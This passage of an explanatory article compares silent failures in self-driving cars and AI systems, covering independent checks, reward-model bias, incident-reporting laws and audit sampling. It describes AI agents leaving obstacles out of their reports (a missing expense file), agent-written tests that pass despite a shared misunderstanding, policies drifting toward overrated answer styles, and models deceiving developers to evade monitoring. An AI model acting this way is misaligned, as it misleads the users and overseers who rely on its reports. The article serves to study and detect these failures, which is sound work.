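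Now suppose a radar check catches 90% of the missed vehicles in both conditions, regardless of what the first detector did. The number of silent failures falls from 1,850 to 185. If the developer instead adds a second camera-based detector that fails on the same images, the number stays at 1,850. Radar also gives false alarms, for example from metal signs above the road, so the software still has to decide which sensor to trust.

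The same problem can arise inside a network when the camera works perfectly. Many detectors compute their score from features h(x) that the network has already extracted from an image x. If a crate and a patch of bare road produce the same features, then

h(crate) = h(road), so s(h(crate)) = s(h(road))

for any score s. Better formulas can't recover a difference that the features have lost. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained on cats and vehicles came close to this with dogs.

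Extra sensors help only if the fault is in the sensing. Lidar, radar and cameras can all detect a traffic cone, but if one piece of software decides which lane the cones close, its mistakes affect the evidence from all three. In Tempe, the radar and lidar both detected Herzberg, and the failure came later, in how the software combined its labels for her with her motion.

An independent check therefore has to bypass the step that failed. The Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance, so a closure schedule could have warned the cars even if no camera recognised a sign. Waymo added operational measures that identify planned construction zones. A schedule won't list emergency closures, though, so in those cases the car still has to recognise from the cones that the road is closed.

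### Independent evidence for text

A second sensor, such as radar, gives a car new information about the road. A language model gets a comparable benefit only from a check that uses evidence from outside the model. If the model is just asked to check its own answer, the extra computation may help it find a mistake, but it has no new information to work with.

Tests can check an agent's code without relying on how confident the agent is. If an agent writes a program to sort invoices by date, a developer can run it on invoices whose correct order is known. But if the agent also writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Suppose a customer writes 03/04 for 3 April and the agent reads it as 4 March. A test that expects March will pass, and the customer will get a wrongly sorted list with a report that all tests passed.

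Retrieval gives the model text from outside its own weights. A current medical reference can correct a dose that the model would otherwise get wrong. A random web page is less independent, because it may repeat a misconception that the model learned from similar pages. The model can also make errors when interpreting a reliable source, so a stronger check uses ordinary software to compare the dose in the answer with the dose in the reference.

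A separately trained model can also serve as a checker, but its overall accuracy doesn't show how independent it is of the first model. Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the checker judges all 1,000 with 95% accuracy, making 50 mistakes. The checker misses five of the 100 errors if its mistakes are spread evenly, but 50 if they all fall on the first model's errors. A developer should therefore measure the checker on the answers that the first model got wrong.

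A checker with different training is likely to help, but choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee different training. Two developers may use much of the same web text and reward similar styles of answer. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested were pretrained separately but still overrated the same lists. They had all learned from the same preference data, so a checker trained on other judgements might have been more independent.

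### Errors on familiar prompts

Most silent failures of a language model may be unrelated to novelty. In the earlier example of a million prompts, 1% are novel, and the model correctly answers 70% of the novel prompts and 95% of the familiar ones. A detector flags 95% of the novel prompts and 1% of the familiar ones.

| Prompts | Wrong answers with a flag | Wrong answers without a flag |
|---|---|---|
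| Familiar | 495 | 49,005 |
| Novel | 2,850 | 150 |

About 94% of the wrong answers are not flagged. A perfect novelty detector would hardly change this, because it would flag only 3,000 of the 52,500 errors. The other 49,500 are on familiar prompts, which it would not flag.

The total depends on the invented error rates. If the model answered 99.9% of familiar prompts correctly, it would make only 990 errors on them, and novel prompts would account for about three-quarters of all errors. Novelty detection can therefore become more useful as a model improves on familiar prompts, provided the model doesn't improve as quickly on novel ones.

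### Wrong rewards that become habits

A reward model's error may be silent twice. Nobody notices it during training, and afterwards the policy's behaviour no longer looks unusual.

Even a small error is enough. Suppose 8% of a policy's answers are lists, and the reward model overrates every list by 0.24 points. In a comparison between two equally good answers, it would give the list a 56% chance of being preferred instead of 50%, which a developer could easily overlook. Now suppose training finds the best policy under a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1. By the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the odds of a list are multiplied by

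exp(0.24 / 0.1) ≈ 11

If lists and other answers otherwise get the same rewards, the odds of a list rise from 8:92 to roughly 88:92, so nearly half of the answers are now lists. Each list may be a reasonable answer, with nothing unusual for an individual novelty score to detect. If the developer later builds a detector with the trained policy's answers as its reference, lists will be among the most familiar examples.

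The change is easy to find by comparing groups of answers from before and after training. With 1,000 answers from each stage, the number of lists would rise from about 80 to nearly 490. But someone has to think of counting lists. A change in how often answers agree with the user or omit an awkward fact would take more work to measure.

The error can also spread, because the policy may repeat the rewarded behaviour on prompts that the reward model never scored.

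### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent can have clear evidence of a problem and still not tell the user. OpenAI measured this in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's expenses from 12 monthly files, and the file for August is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 and reports a total of £110,000. The number looks plausible, the sentence is fluent and the arithmetic is correct, so a detector that checks only the final report has almost no evidence of the failure. The log of the agent's actions, however, contains a "file not found" message.

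This case differs from the crate on the road because the agent already has the evidence in its context but fails to report it. It is closer to the flood in San Antonio, except that the agent also hides the problem, perhaps unintentionally, from the person who could respond to it.

OpenAI found that instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. But they rely on the model that writes the report to follow them. A separate program could read the log, list every required file that the agent failed to open, and attach the list to the report. It would have listed the August file regardless of what the agent wrote.

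Listing every failed action would be less useful. An agent might fail at 15 steps of a 200-step task and recover from 14 of those failures by correcting a file name or trying again. A user who receives 15 warnings each time may stop reading them. The program therefore has to identify the unresolved failures, and for a vague task such as "research our competitors" this may require another language model, which can also make mistakes.

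General-purpose detectors do poorly at this, as the tool-use tests by Feng and colleagues showed. Comparing an agent's claim with the tool's output is simpler than judging whether the whole conversation looks unusual.

### How failures come to light

A crash leaves damage and witnesses even if the car's software detected nothing. US regulators also require companies to report certain crashes under a standing order from 2021. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The regulator learned of seven of the nine Tesla crashes from reports under this order or from the media, and of the other two from Tesla.

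Crash reporting still omits near misses and crashes that the company can't identify in its own data. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so a crash count would have left them out. California's new rules are broader and require companies to give the DMV details of any incident involving their cars within 72 hours, or within 24 hours for serious cases marked for priority review, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also announces wider data reporting and new enforcement tools.

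Recall filings add a public record of what the company thinks went wrong and when it applied a remedy, so outsiders can compare that date with later incidents. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether a Waymo update had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses, because most of the violations had happened after the update. Without the date, those violations would have looked like more of a known fault instead of evidence that the repair hadn't worked.

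AI developers have reporting duties too, but these mostly cover severe harm. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk (one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.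 The act exempts the reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't study individual cases as they can with recall filings.

A missing August file meets neither definition, and a wrong reward during training usually wouldn't either. A wrong medical dose might count under the EU law if it seriously harmed someone. But the developer would have to learn of the harm and connect it to the chatbot's answer, and a patient may never mention the chatbot to a doctor. The results on unreported obstacles became public because OpenAI ran the tests and published them.

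Developers can look for silent failures by checking a random sample of outputs that no detector flagged. In the example of a million prompts, about 5% of the unflagged answers are wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about 15 errors. Rare failures are much harder to find. If reviewers check n answers and find no errors, an error rate p is still plausible as long as the chance of such a clean sample is at least 5%:

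(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, which gives p up to about 3/n

If reviewers check 300 answers and find no errors, the error rate could still be 1%, or about 10,000 errors in a million answers. To show that a dangerous error occurs less than once in 100,000 answers, they would need to check about 300,000 without finding one. Reviewers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from answers where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those about medical doses or payments.

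The reviewers also need evidence the original detector didn't have. A reviewer who reads only the expense report will probably approve the £110,000, but would find the missing file by opening the log.
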